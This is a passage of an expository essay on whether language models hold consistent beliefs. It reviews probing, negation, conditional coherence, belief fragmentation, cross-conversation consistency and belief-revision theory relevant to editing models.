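One dataset paired each statement with its negation. Sadiekh and colleagues made a control version by replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". If the probe had merely reacted to an extra word, the index should have changed little. In the larger models, it changed by 0.32 on average, but differed by only 0.07 between the negation pairs and a dataset that also contained freely reworded pairs. The word "not" appeared about equally often in harmful and safe statements, so the probe could not have succeeded just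 by detecting it. The index tended to be lower in instruction-tuned models.

These results show that something in the larger models responds to the meaning of "not", but they are less informative about contradictory beliefs. A probe that assigns 0.5 to every statement has an index of 0.5. The median index was 0.41 among the layers of larger models where the probe separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy. A probe that assigned 0.71 to the safe statement and 0.29 to the harmful one, a modest gap, would score about the same. Also, the reworded pairs are not strict opposites, so a high value for both need not be a contradiction.

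The largest doubt, which Farquhar and colleagues raised, is whether a probe that separates harmful statements from safe ones has found what the network represents as true or what it represents as acceptable to say. Both properties reverse under negation, so the index does not distinguish them.

### When answers do not follow the representation

A contradiction in a model's answers may arise after the network has worked out the truth. In *Represented but Misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probes with answers on 748 pairs of negated statements about cities, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The six models included base models, trained only to predict text, and versions fine-tuned into assistants. The measure d′ shows how well true statements are ranked above false ones. It is 0 for guessing, negative when false statements rank higher, and at most 4.54 with this many pairs.

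| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The OLMo 2 base model's answers favoured a true statement over a false one about 71% of the time. The Apertus base model's answers did so only about 27% of the time, so they tended to be backwards. The two Gemma base models seldom answered "True" or "False", so their figures are less reliable. Yet the probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in every base model. On affirmative statements about assorted facts, the gap between probe and answer was much smaller (2.15 against 1.79 for OLMo 2), because the main limit there was which facts the model had learned.

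Laubrock concludes that the base models represented the truth of the negated statements but read it out incorrectly. The perfect scores do not quite establish this. Every statement in the set contained "not", so a probe could get them all right by detecting whether the city and country belong together and reversing the answer, even if the network had never combined the fact with the negation. Laubrock's data suggest that the signal for whether the city and country belong together was prominent. A probe trained on the affirmative statements ranked the negated ones the wrong way round in both base models, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. After fine-tuning, d′ was 0.69 and 3.05, respectively.

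To help locate the fault, Laubrock also copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model, at one layer and for selected words, and measured how much of the improvement this reproduced. In Apertus, copying activations on the words after the statement, which include the prompt "Answer:", reproduced 96% of the improvement at layer 10 of 32. Copying those on the statement itself never reproduced more than 23%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have repaired a read-out failure. In OLMo 2, copying activations on the statement itself reproduced 82% at layer 12, so fine-tuning had changed how the network represented the sentence. The two models had made similar mistakes for different reasons, which nobody could have told from their answers.

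In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence of a read-out problem. They asked six models to complete sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and compared each model's preference for a correct word with its preference for a wrong one. The models preferred the correct word 92% to 97% of the time without the negation, but only 45% to 58% with it, which is about chance. One typical error was to complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Even so, adding the negation moved the models' preferences in the right direction in 95% to 98% of cases.

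The cause was partly attention in the later layers, which promoted words that usually occur near the negated one, such as "frog" after "amphibian". When Zhou and colleagues stopped the later layers from drawing on any words except the first and the last, accuracy on negated sentences rose to 64–69%. They also found that the middle layers often represent the negated phrase as a whole, treating "not gas" as something like "solid".

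So part of the failure comes from a shortcut that overrides a better answer. But about a third of the answers were still wrong without the shortcut. The 95% figure is also easy to reach, because a model can respond to the negation and still be firmly wrong. For example, adding "cannot" might reduce the odds of "bird" over a correct answer from 100:1 to 10:1.

### Statements the model has no view on

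Contrast-consistent search penalises a probe for assigning a probability of one half to both a statement and its negation. But one half may be the right probability for a proposition that was absent from the model's training data. Someone can consistently believe neither p nor not-p, and closure requires only that they believe "p or not-p". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore trained probes to classify statements as true, false or neither.

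Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented names to create statements that no model could have learned about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They also used true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, both affirmative and negated. They tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes with only "true" and "false" categories often confidently classified the invented statements as one or the other, even after the researchers added a way to indicate uncertainty.

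A probe that must label every statement true or false can inflate a count of contradictions. It may mistakenly label both "Staakess is in Marbate" and its negation true when the network has no belief about either, and this error would be counted as an inconsistency in the network.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe has separate detectors for statements that are true, false or neither. It also examines every word of a statement, because a sentence like "Riga is in Latvia" has no truth value until its last word, and the signal may not be fully preserved at the final full stop. This probe generalized to unfamiliar subjects better than the others. Shifting activations along its truth direction changed the probability of the correct word more than that of a random word, so the direction has some effect on the model's output.

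Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the directions for truth and falsehood together took up nearly two dimensions, so they were not opposites. If they had been opposites, one number would have described both, and evidence against p would automatically have been evidence for not-p. A low value for truth is therefore a poor guide to whether the network represents a statement as false.

All the statements in the "neither" group contain made-up words, so the detector might be responding to unfamiliar spelling rather than to the model's lack of a belief about them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that these statements need further validation. A good test would use statements about real but obscure towns, or about events after the model's training ended.

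### Coherence between statements and conditionals

Dies and colleagues used the same three subjects and the same kind of probe to test a larger part of logic. They studied 12 fine-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion weights each. For each statement, a probe estimated the probabilities that the model represents it as true, false or neither. They counted a statement as a belief if "true" was the most probable.

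They then formed sentences like "Given x, P", where P is a belief and x is any statement the model does not reject. A second probe estimated the same three probabilities for each sentence. They used a rule from the logic of conditionals that gives "Given x, P" the same value as P unless x is false, in which case the conditional is neither true nor false.

The rule limits what coherent probabilities can look like. Write p, x and c for the probabilities of P, of x and of the conditional, with T, F and N for true, false and neither. The conditional is true only in cases where P is true, and false only where P is false. It is neither whenever x is false, and otherwise only when P is neither. So

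c_T ≤ p_T

c_F ≤ p_F

x_F ≤ c_N ≤ p_N + x_F

Dies and colleagues prove that one set of underlying probabilities can produce all three readings exactly when these conditions hold. Suppose the first probe gives "Surat is in India" a probability of 0.97 of being true, 0.01 of being false and 0.02 of being neither, and gives "Riga is in Latvia" a probability of 0.01 of being false. "Given Riga is in Latvia, Surat is in India" can then have a probability of at most 0.01 of being false and at most 0.03 of being neither. If the second probe reports 0.04 and 0.06, it exceeds both limits.

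The real readings broke those two limits most often. Each combination of model and subject produced roughly 700,000 to a million pairs, and at most 0.206% of the pairs in any combination met every condition for coherence. Most of the departures were small, however. Dies and colleagues measured how far the nine probabilities for each pair would have to move, on a root-mean-square average, to become coherent. The median across models was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word meanings.

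Averaging over nine numbers can make a discrepancy look smaller than it is. If the whole correction moved probability from one answer to another within a single statement, these distances would correspond to shifts of about 3, 11 and 13 percentage points. The first shift is slight, but either of the other two could change a verdict close to the threshold.

Dies and colleagues used the same readings to compute a graded version of Leitgeb's stability. The score for a belief P is the share of statements x for which the model's support for P stays at or above a threshold when x is supposed. The threshold is the lowest probability of truth that the probe gave to any of that model's beliefs on that subject. The typical model averaged 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings. A coherent believer would score close to 1, because most of these suppositions have no bearing on P.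 For example, supposing that Riga is in Latvia is no reason to doubt that Surat is in India. Scores of 0.71 and 0.74 suggest that irrelevant information often disturbs either the network's representation or the probe's reading of it.

To test whether the stability scores predict behaviour, researchers paired beliefs that had almost the same probability but different stability. They asked the model whether each belief was true, then challenged its answer three times with remarks such as "I'm not convinced." On average, the model's confidence moved more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The effect was small, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in only 12 combinations, including one where confidence moved more for the more stable beliefs. Stability seems to capture something about the network, but it would not help much to predict how a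 model will respond to pressure on a particular claim.

Three features of the method make it hard to tell how much of the measured incoherence comes from the network rather than the probes. Dies and colleagues trained one probe for single statements and another for conditionals, so a mismatch between the probes could make a coherent network look incoherent. The training could also make a network look more coherent than it is, because the labels for the conditionals came from the same rule that the test applies. Finally, a simpler type of probe produced larger departures from coherence on the same models, so at least some of the incoherence depends on the probe.

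In one of their checks, "x and P" and "P and x" produced different activations and different estimated probabilities, even though they mean the same thing. The activations should differ because the network reads from left to right, but an ideal measure of belief would give both orders the same probability.

The test also checks only one pair at a time, so it would miss a conflict like the one among the three Oslo beliefs. Dies and colleagues point out that passing every pairwise test would not show that a single set of probabilities fits all of a model's beliefs.

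### Validity and plausibility

Closure concerns what follows from a model's beliefs, so a network that achieves it by reasoning must recognise when an argument is valid, meaning that its premises entail its conclusion. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found that models partly confuse validity with the truth of the conclusion. They built 1,280 arguments, each with two premises and a conclusion. One was "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats", which is valid but has a false conclusion.

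When Qwen2.5-32B answered without writing out any reasoning, it correctly labelled all the valid arguments with true conclusions, but only 61% of those with false conclusions. It correctly labelled 98% of the invalid arguments with false conclusions, and 68% of those with true conclusions. People make the same kind of mistake, which psychologists call a content effect.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then compared activations and found one direction that separated arguments the model labelled valid from those it labelled invalid, and another that separated statements it labelled true from those it labelled false. The cosine similarity between these directions was between 0.53 and 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. The validity direction had a similarity of at most 0.13 to the direction for a different yes-or-no judgement, about which of two categories includes the other, so the overlap was not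 just a shared signal for answering "yes".

Part of the overlap between the truth and validity directions could come from how the validity direction was found. Arguments were sorted by the model's own verdicts, and a model that favours true conclusions will put more of them in the "valid" group, which would tilt the direction towards truth. But the truth direction was found with separate statements, and adding it to the activations while the model judged arguments made the model call invalid arguments valid. The confusion between truth and validity therefore affects how the network reaches its verdicts, and better probes would not remove it.

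Confusing validity with truth would also mislead anyone who checked closure by asking a model whether one of its beliefs follows from others. The model might approve a true conclusion that does not follow, or reject a false one that does, even though a false consequence often reveals a mistaken belief. Letting the models write out their reasoning greatly reduced this confusion. For Qwen2.5-32B, the average accuracy gap between arguments where the conclusion's truth matched the argument's validity and arguments where it did not fell from 35 percentage points to 10. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 21 points to 1. The directions for validity and truth still remained closely aligned, so the models seem to have overcome the confusion by taking more steps, while the underlying tendency remained.

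## Whether a model has one set of beliefs or several

Two conflicting verdicts are a contradiction only if one believer holds both. Suppose Mia gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.8 and Tom gives it 0.2. A bettor can pay Tom 20 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, sell Mia an identical ticket for 80 cents, and keep 60 cents whether or not it rains. Neither Mia nor Tom is incoherent, since each may win their own bet. But one person who quoted both prices would be certain to lose 60 cents.

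It is not obvious which of these cases a language model resembles. The same weights run in thousands of conversations at once, and these conversations usually have no access to one another. The model also learned from text by people who disagree. When it gives two users opposite answers to the same question, it may be contradicting itself, or it may be more like Mia and Tom.

### Beliefs in fragments

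Philosophers had already faced this question about people. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis recalled once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true. Yet Lewis did not believe everything, as the principle of explosion would require, and he never believed the conjunction of all three.

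Lewis explained this by saying that his beliefs came in overlapping fragments. One fragment contained the direction of the street, another contained the direction of the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. He used different fragments in different situations, perhaps the first for directions to a shop and the second for a train journey. When he put everything together, he changed his mind and concluded that both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

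Each fragment can be consistent and closed. The first entails that the railway does not run north to south, and the second contains the belief that it does. Lewis therefore believed a proposition in one fragment and its denial in another, but no fragment contained both, so explosion could not occur. On this account, adjunction holds within a fragment but not across fragments.

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) extend the idea to degrees of belief. They represent a person's state of mind by a family of probability functions, one for each condition under which the person might have to choose. They also assume enough local coherence for successive batches of obvious logical information to become available as the person's attention shifts. The person can then maximise expected value in each situation without being logically omniscient.

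The main evidence for fragments is that people often have information that guides some of their behaviour but not all of it. Someone may be able to type a password but not recite it. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, argues that a fragmented model can explain such cases better than a unified one. There are other explanations, however. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another approach to the limits on what people can access and deduce. Chip knows his card's code but not whether it is prime, perhaps because he hasn't done the arithmetic rather than because he stored the answer in a separate compartment.

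A critic may object that a defender can explain away any contradiction by dividing the model's beliefs into fragments. If a model places Oslo in Norway in one chat and in Sweden in the next, the defender can always assign the two answers to different fragments, so no model would count as inconsistent.

The objection succeeds against anyone who invents fragments after seeing the answers. A useful account has to state in advance which fragment applies under which conditions, and the beliefs in each fragment have to fit together and predict more than one answer. A fragment that covers a single question only restates its answer. Even real fragmentation does not excuse inconsistency, since Lewis's beliefs about the railway were still partly false and he was right to revise them. Egan lists how to judge the rationality of fragmented believers among the open problems.

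### Consistent authors, inconsistent verdicts

One reason to expect several sets of beliefs in a language model is that its training text contains several. A model that blends them may end up with verdicts that none of the authors would accept. Suppose three authors rank Hob, Nob and Cob by height, tallest first:

| | Hob taller than Nob | Nob taller than Cob | Cob taller than Hob |
|---|---|---|---|
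| Author 1: Hob, Nob, Cob | yes | yes | no |
| Author 2: Nob, Cob, Hob | no | yes | yes |
| Author 3: Cob, Hob, Nob | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Every author is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the three claims, which cannot all be true. Hoek used the same inconsistent set as an example of an opaque contradiction. It takes at least three claims to produce a contradiction this way, because a claim and its denial cannot both get a majority if each author accepts at most one of them.

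Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, tested whether language models acquire contradictions like this. They simulated 120 groups of 5, 15 or 25 authors, each with a consistent ranking of some of 200 items. These simulated authors wrote about their rankings in an artificial language that could express only "x ranks above y" and "x ranks below y". Betz and Richardson trained a new network on each group's texts and had it fill in the missing relation between two items. They took the probability it gave to "above" as its degree of belief.

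These degrees of belief were close to the share of authors who held each view, as long as most authors had a view and could express it. Some networks violated up to one in five of the transitivity constraints that Betz and Richardson checked, and networks tended to violate more of them when the authors' votes also violated more. The correlation was 0.54, so violations in the votes account for about 30% of the variation between networks.

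The experiment shows less about probabilities than about yes-or-no verdicts, because an average of coherent probabilities is always coherent. In the example with Hob, Nob and Cob, each claim has two votes out of three, and the three claims cannot all be true. Coherence requires only that the uncertainties of such claims add up to at least 1. If a model gives each claim a probability of 2/3, each uncertainty is 1/3 and they add up to exactly 1, so nobody could make a Dutch book against the model. The contradiction appears only when someone turns each probability above one half into a "yes", as in the lottery paradox.

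Betz and Richardson's measure does not make this distinction. The measure, which comes from fuzzy logic, counts a violation whenever the two lowest of the three degrees of belief add up to more than 1. They give 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 as an example of a violation, but a probability distribution over the possible rankings can produce exactly these values. Their figure of one in five therefore probably includes some networks that were only uncertain. They also say they have not shown that the same process causes contradictions in models trained on natural language. It might explain cases like one they report in which an older model, XLM-RoBERTa, placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw.

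### Two authors with different styles

If a model can tell the writers of its training text apart, it need not blend their beliefs. In September 2026, Dragonevskiy proved that in this case a perfect predictor of text will give different probabilities for the same claim in different contexts.

Suppose two authors each wrote half of the training text. The first always asserts that coffee stunts growth and the second always denies it. The first writes formally 80% of the time and chattily 20% of the time, and the second does the reverse. Training rewards the model for predicting the next word as accurately as possible, so the ideal model estimates who is writing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a formal passage comes from the first author is

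(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

In a formal context, the model therefore gives "coffee stunts growth" a probability of 0.8. In a chatty context it gives the same claim 0.2. In general, if the first author writes in the formal style with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and the second writes in the chatty style with the same probability, the model's two answers are

(1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2

which differ by ρ. A bettor who buys the claim in the chatty context and sells it in the formal one gains ρ whether or not coffee stunts growth. In the example this is 60 cents on two one-dollar tickets, or 0.3 per unit staked, which is the scale that the incoherence score uses.

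More data and larger models do not remove the inconsistency between contexts, because they only bring the model closer to the ideal predictor, which has the same inconsistency. The model is coherent within each context, but ordinary training never compares contexts, since it scores each prediction only against the text that follows it.

An obvious objection is that the model is making no error, since style is evidence about who is writing and a predictor that ignored it would predict less well. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that the evidence stops being relevant once people use the model to answer questions. A user's choice to ask about coffee formally is not evidence about how coffee affects growth. Training gives the model no way to discount the style, because it never identified which changes of wording preserve a question's meaning.

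The reply is convincing within its scope. The two numbers are correct estimates of how often an author writing in each style would assert the claim. They conflict only if a user takes both as estimates of whether the claim is true. Hofweber and colleagues would say that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs that could conflict. The theorem is consistent with that view, but it shows that such a model cannot both imitate its authors perfectly and give every user the same answer.

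The style of a text may also be some evidence of whether its claims are true. A claim in the style of a medical journal is probably more reliable than one in the style of a gossip column, so a reader who finds it in a journal has more reason to trust it. A user who merely imitates the journal's style in a question doesn't provide that evidence.

Dragonevskiy also measured this kind of gap in models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. The models' probabilities were close to coherent when all the questions had the same format. But a bettor could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked by combining bets across formats, or on a claim and its negation. The worst case was the largest model on facts it was unsure of. These results fit the theorem, but they do not show that disagreement between authors caused the gap, since changing the format could affect a model's probabilities for other reasons.

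### Asking in separate conversations

Andrews and Sarkar asked every question in a fresh session, because many users of a model ask it questions without sharing any context. They gave each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Four ranges and their combinations made 14 questions for each stock and day. The three forecasts of about 0.40, 0.38 and 0.82 that failed to add up came from separate sessions.

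Across 15 models, the average incoherence score ranged from about 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to about 0.2 for Mistral Small 3.2. The largest change needed to make a set of forecasts coherent was typically about 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and about 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

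Andrews and Sarkar then added irrelevant remarks to the prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. One was "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Others mentioned a phone battery at 70% or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Most of the remarks made the forecasts less coherent, and the worst raised the model's incoherence score about tenfold. That score had started so low that the model was still more coherent than the weakest models were without distractions.

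With the remark about coffee, the 14 forecasts fitted together less well than before. This is evidence against the idea that the remark brings up a different fragment of the model's beliefs, because the same remark accompanied every question and a single fragment should have given forecasts that fit together. The gut feeling may simply have pulled every forecast towards 70%, including forecasts for an event and its opposite, which cannot both be 70% likely.

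Chance does not explain the incoherence either. GPT-OSS-120B answered 95% of the questions the same way in all five repetitions, and averaging the repetitions reduced the incoherence only a little. The model seems to work out a stable answer to each question without making it consistent with its other answers. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared.

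Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with questions about future political, economic and social events. They tested whether a model gave an event the same probability under two descriptions, whether its probabilities for a full set of alternatives added up to 1, and whether it ever rated an event as more likely than another event that the first entailed. When they asked in separate chats, the answers broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked within one chat, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one of 30 scenarios for Gemma 4 31B. These counts do not measure how large the violations were.

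Filbry and colleagues conclude that models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation shared across chats. That may be right, but a model can also use its earlier answers within a single chat. If it has given rain a probability of 0.6, it can subtract from 1 to get 0.4 for no rain, whether or not it had any view about the weather before the chat began. Coherence within a chat is therefore weak evidence that the model has a coherent set of beliefs, though it does show that much of the incoherence between chats is avoidable.

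Even for a single question, two ways of reading a model's probability can give conflicting results. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a certain label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. They measured the probability the model gave to "yes" as its next word, and they also had it write down a probability. By the first method, the probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to only 0.74 on average, and the model rejected both in 196 of 480 pairs. By the second, they added up to 1.05. Anyone who thinks the model has a single degree of belief about each label must explain which method, if either, measures it.

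### Rewording the question

If a model's answers change whenever someone rewords a question, it may have no settled belief. If they conflict in the same way under every wording, the conflict is more likely to belong to the model. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated these two possibilities for seven models, using the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

The sum runs over all the possible states z of something the model has to infer. In one problem, three news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. A newspaper called the Gazette is either careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from its record. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The probability that the plant will close is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. So the overall probability is

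0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

Potash asked for each of these quantities in a separate call and compared the model's direct answer with the total computed from its other answers. He measured the gap in log-odds, where the log-odds of p are log(p / (1 − p)). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. For some problems he used three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". He estimated the noise from how much each problem's gap changed between wordings, then subtracted this to find how much of the gap persisted.

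| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Noise from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it gives large discrepancies extra weight. For example, DeepSeek V4-Pro's direct answer almost exactly matched the total computed from its other answers on most problems, but the two were persistently far apart on a few.

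The two most coherent models were off by less than two percentage points on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but for different reasons. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging its answers over several wordings would remove much of the gap. Gemini's gaps varied about as much with the wording, but around values other than zero, so averaging would still leave a gap. The gap that remains after averaging was clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only 83 comparisons for each model.

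Within every model, answers with larger gaps between the two estimates also tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is automatic, because when two estimates of one quantity are far apart, at least one must be wrong. A user who does not know the right answer can therefore treat a large gap as a sign of error, but cannot tell from the gap which estimate is wrong. The direct answer was usually the worse of the two for Gemini, while the computed total was usually worse for Haiku and DeepSeek. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence, either across models or across one model's attempts at the same problem.

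Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, found a related link between stability and truth. They treat a model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability. To bring out the different views, they changed the context by putting an irrelevant sentence before each question, such as a remark about tourists visiting a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They compared 30 answers with the added sentence to 30 without it.

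Answers that changed less across contexts were more likely to be correct. On simple arithmetic problems, averaged over 16 models, stability ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 92% of the time, compared with 86% for agreement between repeated answers to the unchanged question. On high-school statistics, the figures were only 60% and 58%. A model can give the same wrong answer in every context, so stability is better evidence that the model has a settled view than that the view is true.

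Some tests that appear to measure consistency measure only reliability. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question belonged to a family of four similar questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But when a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, the average fell to 86%.

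Much of that fall comes from requiring all 16 answers in a family to be right. A model that made independent errors on 3% of its tries would get all 16 right in only 61% of families. The real models did better because their errors clustered on certain questions. The questions in a family may also have different correct answers, so a model that miscounts the mugs in one picture and counts them correctly in another has made a mistake without contradicting itself. The closest thing to a contradiction in this test is a model giving different answers to the same question on different tries. Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others, and the rest to questions that it always got wrong.

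### The weights, the conversation or the persona

Attributing beliefs to a model would have little point if each answer depended only on the wording of its prompt. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one number could account for many different answers about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three areas. A model had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, read a game of Werewolf and judge whether a certain player was secretly the werewolf, or predict the results of social science experiments.

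For every case they asked 16 questions in separate prompts. Some asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet at certain odds. They assumed that the model had a degree of belief z about each case, and that the probability P of deciding "yes" depended on it as follows:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × log(z / (1 − z))

They fitted α and β separately for each decision and required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always made "yes" more likely. Then, for new cases, they inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest of the answers.

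For the most capable models, the predictions ordered answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Smolin and Wilder also tried two hidden numbers for each case instead of one and found no detectable improvement. If the probability questions and the decisions had drawn on separate fragments, a second number should have helped. This is the best evidence here that capable models have something like a single belief behind many answers. However, the prompts covered the same case in fairly similar settings and were not designed to bring out different authors or characters.

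Smolin and Wilder then asked whether such beliefs belong to the model or to an instance of it, meaning the weights together with the text of one conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers about a case depended on which passage came before.

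So two conversations that begin with the same information can arrive at different beliefs. Neither belief is better supported, since the passages differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. But the weights also contribute a good deal, because answers that followed one passage still helped to predict answers that followed another, though usually less well than they predicted other answers that followed the same passage. In the terms used earlier, the stored beliefs are in the weights, and the conversation can move the current judgement some way from them.

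A third candidate for the holder of beliefs is the persona, the character that a model adopts. If a user asks a model to play a flat-earther and it says that the Earth is flat, this does not contradict what it tells other users. The two-author theorem makes personas harder to dismiss, because a predictor can take on an author's views in response to style alone. A user who gets the chatty author's opinion of coffee has not asked for role-play and has no sign that it is happening. Smolin and Wilder mention personas as possible holders of beliefs, but their experiment compares only models and instances.

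Whether to treat the whole model or each conversation as the believer depends partly on who relies on the answers. A patient who reads one conversation about a drug needs the advice to be consistent within that conversation. An insurer that uses the model to set prices in thousands of separate conversations has to honour all of those prices, so it needs consistency across conversations. If the model gives the same risk a probability of 0.8 in one conversation and 0.2 in another, a customer who finds both quotes can profit from the difference, and the insurer is bound by both even if they are attributed to different believers.

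## Whether a changed belief changes its consequences

A network may place Oslo in Europe because it stored that fact directly, or because it combines its beliefs that Oslo is in Norway and Norway is in Europe. Engineers can test this by changing one belief and checking whether the others change. If they make the network place Norway in Asia and it still places Oslo in Europe, its beliefs now conflict.

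### Why nobody can remove just one belief

Logicians worked out what changing a belief requires long before anyone could edit a language model. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published what people now call the AGM theory, which treats a person's beliefs as a set that includes everything that follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes the theory's three operations. Expansion adds a proposition and everything that then follows. Contraction removes a proposition. Revision adds a proposition while keeping the set consistent, usually by first removing that proposition's denial.

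Contraction can never remove only one proposition. If a closed set contains the two facts about Norway, removing "Oslo is in Europe" requires removing at least one of those facts too, because together they entail it. The same problem arises even for a belief that rests on no others. Let p be any belief in the set that is not a truth of logic, and let q be an unrelated proposition, such as that it is raining in Bergen.

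1. Since p entails both "p or q" and "p or not-q", the closed set contains both.
2. These two together entail p, because q is either true or false.
3. So a closed set without p must also lack at least one of them.

Logic does not determine which belief to give up. Someone who believes that Oslo is in Norway and that Norway is in Europe, and then learns that Oslo is not in Europe, can restore consistency by giving up either belief. AGM therefore adds a function that selects the best of the largest subsets of the old beliefs that do not entail the unwanted proposition. The person keeps only the beliefs that all the selected subsets share. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are for inquiry, which he called their entrenchment. A person would then usually give up a single fact before a law of nature. They might also give up "Oslo is in Norway" before "Norway is in Europe",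 since giving up the latter would also affect their beliefs about Bergen and Trondheim.

Engineers who edit language models must also choose which belief to revise. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) discusses the rule that siblings have the same father. If an engineer tells a model that two people are siblings, and the model gives them different fathers, changing either father would satisfy the rule. A test that accepts only one of these changes may mark a rational revision as wrong.

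Closed sets also give derived beliefs too much weight. Suppose you read that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learn that the book was a novel and stop believing that she had any children. Later a reliable source tells you that she had a child. Under AGM, you must again believe that she had a son and a daughter, because your closed set kept derived conditionals such as "if she had a child, she had a son".

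Sven Ove Hansson and others avoid this by using belief bases. A belief base lists only the beliefs that a person holds independently, and it need not include their logical consequences. The person revises the list and drops any consequence that it no longer supports. Your list about Cleopatra would contain the beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter. You would drop both when you stopped believing that she had children, and the new source would restore only the belief that she had a child.

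Two belief bases can have the same consequences and still respond differently to new information. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. The same things follow from both sets of beliefs. But when both men learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still thinks Smith will vote for it, while Bob now thinks she won't.

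Abe and Bob had the same beliefs beforehand, so a complete list of those beliefs would not have revealed this difference. Similarly, two networks can both place Oslo in Europe, one through a direct link and the other by way of Norway. We can tell them apart by editing a belief and checking what else changes, but not by comparing their original answers.

### Early tests of edited models

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), Peter Hase and colleagues proposed some of the first tests of whether a model's beliefs stay logically consistent after an update. They concluded that models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

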